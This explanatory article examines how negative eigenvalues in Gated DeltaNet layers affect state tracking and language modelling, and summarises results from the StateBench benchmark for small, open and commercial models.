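Small synthetic tests isolate the effect of negative eigenvalues. One task was to name the value of one of five variables after a series of updates, so guessing gives 20%. A purely recurrent network with negative eigenvalues stayed almost perfect, while one without them scored 21% after 64 updates and 22% after 128. A hybrid without them scored 36% after 128 updates. When the network had to use the tracked value to look up a bit in a list, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues was nearly perfect, while the one without them scored 57% (guessing gives 50%). Removing negative eigenvalues made little difference to lookup alone.

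The advantage disappears on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues trained matched models at seven sizes and measured their bits per byte on a set of maths, code and question-answering tasks. Lower bits per byte mean better prediction of the text.

| Model | 60M | 100M | 190M | 370M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 1.037 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
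| Hybrid, GDN± | 1.077 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, GDN+ | 1.086 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.828 | 0.757 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Recurrent only, GDN± | 1.080 | 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Recurrent only, GDN+ | 1.070 | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.720 | 0.674 |

The hybrids with GDN± did better at four of the seven sizes, and those with GDN+ did better at the other three, including the two largest. Among the purely recurrent models, GDN+ did better at six of the seven sizes. At one billion parameters, the hybrid improves on the transformer by 0.013 with negative eigenvalues and by 0.015 without them. Most of the improvement must therefore come from some other feature of the Gated DeltaNet layers, or from mixing them with attention, rather than from negative eigenvalues.

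This may conflict with the explanation Merrill and colleagues offer for the hybrid's efficiency. They treat language modelling as many separate tasks and argue that a network able to represent more of them needs less data. If so, GDN± should also learn more efficiently than GDN+. They acknowledge this and suggest that GDN+ may have unknown abilities of its own. Another possibility is that exact counting over long distances rarely helps to predict ordinary text. The models compared had at most one billion parameters, so a difference could still appear in larger ones.

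Grazzi and colleagues had found something similar in language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Training remained stable with the wider range of eigenvalues. Overall prediction got slightly worse, but DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, three other hybrids with DeltaNet-type layers, do not use negative eigenvalues.

Mishra and colleagues report that their non-linear layer tracked three objects perfectly on sequences longer than those it was trained on. At seven billion parameters, they also report that hybrids using the layer had perplexity, another measure of prediction error, 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than Gated DeltaNet hybrids. They attribute the poor record of older non-linear networks on language mainly to those networks' small states, so better state tracking need not be the reason for this gain either.

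### StateBench and its four levels

Parity and the rearrangements of five objects are at opposite ends of a wide range of tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* covers the tasks in between with StateBench, a set of problems about the final values of 2 to 16 variables after 8 to 64,000 assignments.

| Level | Typical assignment | What the solver must be able to do |
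|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Give x the constant value 4 | Remember a value that never changes |
| Aperiodic, or star-free | Give x the value 4, and later 2 | Replace one value with another |
| Soluble, or solvable | Add 5 to x, modulo some number | Count |
| General | Swap x and y | Track arbitrary rearrangements |

All four versions of a problem come from the same original, which mixes swaps with 1 to 64 assignments of new constants. To make the easier versions, the researchers replaced each swap with additions that give the same values, or with the values themselves. For the easiest version, they replaced every assignment with the variable's initial value. The versions therefore have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions, and differ only in the kind of update.

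The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on problems with up to 64,000, which is 250 times as many as in the longest training problem.

| Architecture | R-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position codes | learned, but failed just beyond 256 | did not generalise | not fully learned even up to 256 |
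| Transformer with rotary position codes | learned, and held to about ten times the training length | did not generalise | not fully learned even up to 256 |
| GDN+ | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 256, then failed at once |
| GDN± | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 256, then held to about ten times that length |

Hybrids of GDN and attention behaved much like their GDN layers. Negative eigenvalues helped at the general level. Some choice of weights lets a GDN± network solve these problems at every length, but training found weights that worked only up to a few thousand assignments.

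The researchers also measured a problem's sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. The median was 0.08 for the two easier levels, 0.76 for the soluble level and 0.75 for the general one. Within the general level, models did worse on more sensitive problems. But GDN networks solved the soluble problems and not the general ones, although the two are about equally sensitive, so sensitivity does not fully explain the results. Training GDN networks on the less sensitive problems first made almost no difference.

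### How did GDN+ learn to count?

GDN+'s perfect result on the soluble level was unexpected because, according to older theory, networks with non-negative eigenvalues cannot count. The result also differs from other training results for such networks.

| Experiment | Task | Result with non-negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Grazzi and colleagues | Parity, trained on up to 40 bits | close to guessing on longer strings |
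| Siems and colleagues | Rearranging five variables in code | not reliably learned |
| Merrill and colleagues | Updating five variables in code | close to guessing after 64 updates |
| StateBench, soluble | Adding to a variable, trained on up to 256 assignments | perfect to 64,000 |
| StateBench, general | Swapping variables, trained on up to 256 assignments | perfect to 256, then failed |

None of these successes strictly contradicts the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues, because success on 64,000 assignments does not establish success at every length, and because the theorem does not cover counters that rely on rounding. Nobody has shown that the trained networks use such counters.

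The proof also covers only one symbol repeated many times, whereas each assignment in StateBench takes several tokens. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a product of two DeltaNet matrices with b between 0 and 1 has only non-negative eigenvalues. However, a product of three can have a negative one. For example, three tokens with b = 1 could project the state in turn onto lines at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. A state that starts on the 120-degree line halves in length at each projection and returns to that line pointing the opposite way, so the three updates together multiply it by −1/8. This flips the stored bit but also shrinks the state.

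This counter does not last long, because a 32-bit floating-point number can shrink eightfold only about 42 times before it leaves the normal range. Ten projections spread evenly over the half-turn shrink the state less, so the counter would last for about 174 assignments. Such a mechanism could therefore help a network on sequences of the lengths used in training and then fail on longer ones, but it cannot explain perfect answers after many thousands of additions.

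Features of the test may have made the task easier. Assigning a new constant to a variable restarts its count, although a problem has at most 64 such assignments, so they are rare in the longest problems. The models also seem to have chosen among five possible final states instead of producing the answer. How GDN+ succeeds at this level remains unexplained, but an experiment like the one on the DeltaNet head in layer 12 could help.

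### Models trained on ordinary text

The 275-million-parameter models were trained only on StateBench problems. The same study also tested models trained on general text, including the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. It presented each problem in six forms, such as code, spreadsheet instructions and a story about people moving between rooms, and counted each model's best result on any form.

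Nearly all the models did well on the r-trivial level. On the aperiodic level, the two large models reached only about 90%, and accuracy dropped as the problems got longer. On the general level, every model, including Olmo Hybrid, was at chance at every length. Training on ordinary text had therefore not given Olmo Hybrid's GDN± layers the weights they need for this task.

Scores depended heavily on how a problem was presented. Small models were almost perfect on r-trivial problems presented as magic numbers hidden in a long text, but close to chance on the same problems presented as spreadsheet instructions. A low score can therefore come from trouble with the wording as well as from a failure to track the state.

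Four commercial models released in September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final state themselves. They did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic levels, but on the soluble and general levels their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

The study calls these reasoning models, but does not state how much reasoning they could use or whether they could run code. Both matter, because a model that writes down the variables' values after each assignment needs to make only one small update at a time, and a short program can solve every StateBench problem exactly. The scores therefore don't show what the networks can compute in a single pass, or what the models can do with tools. The study also did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.
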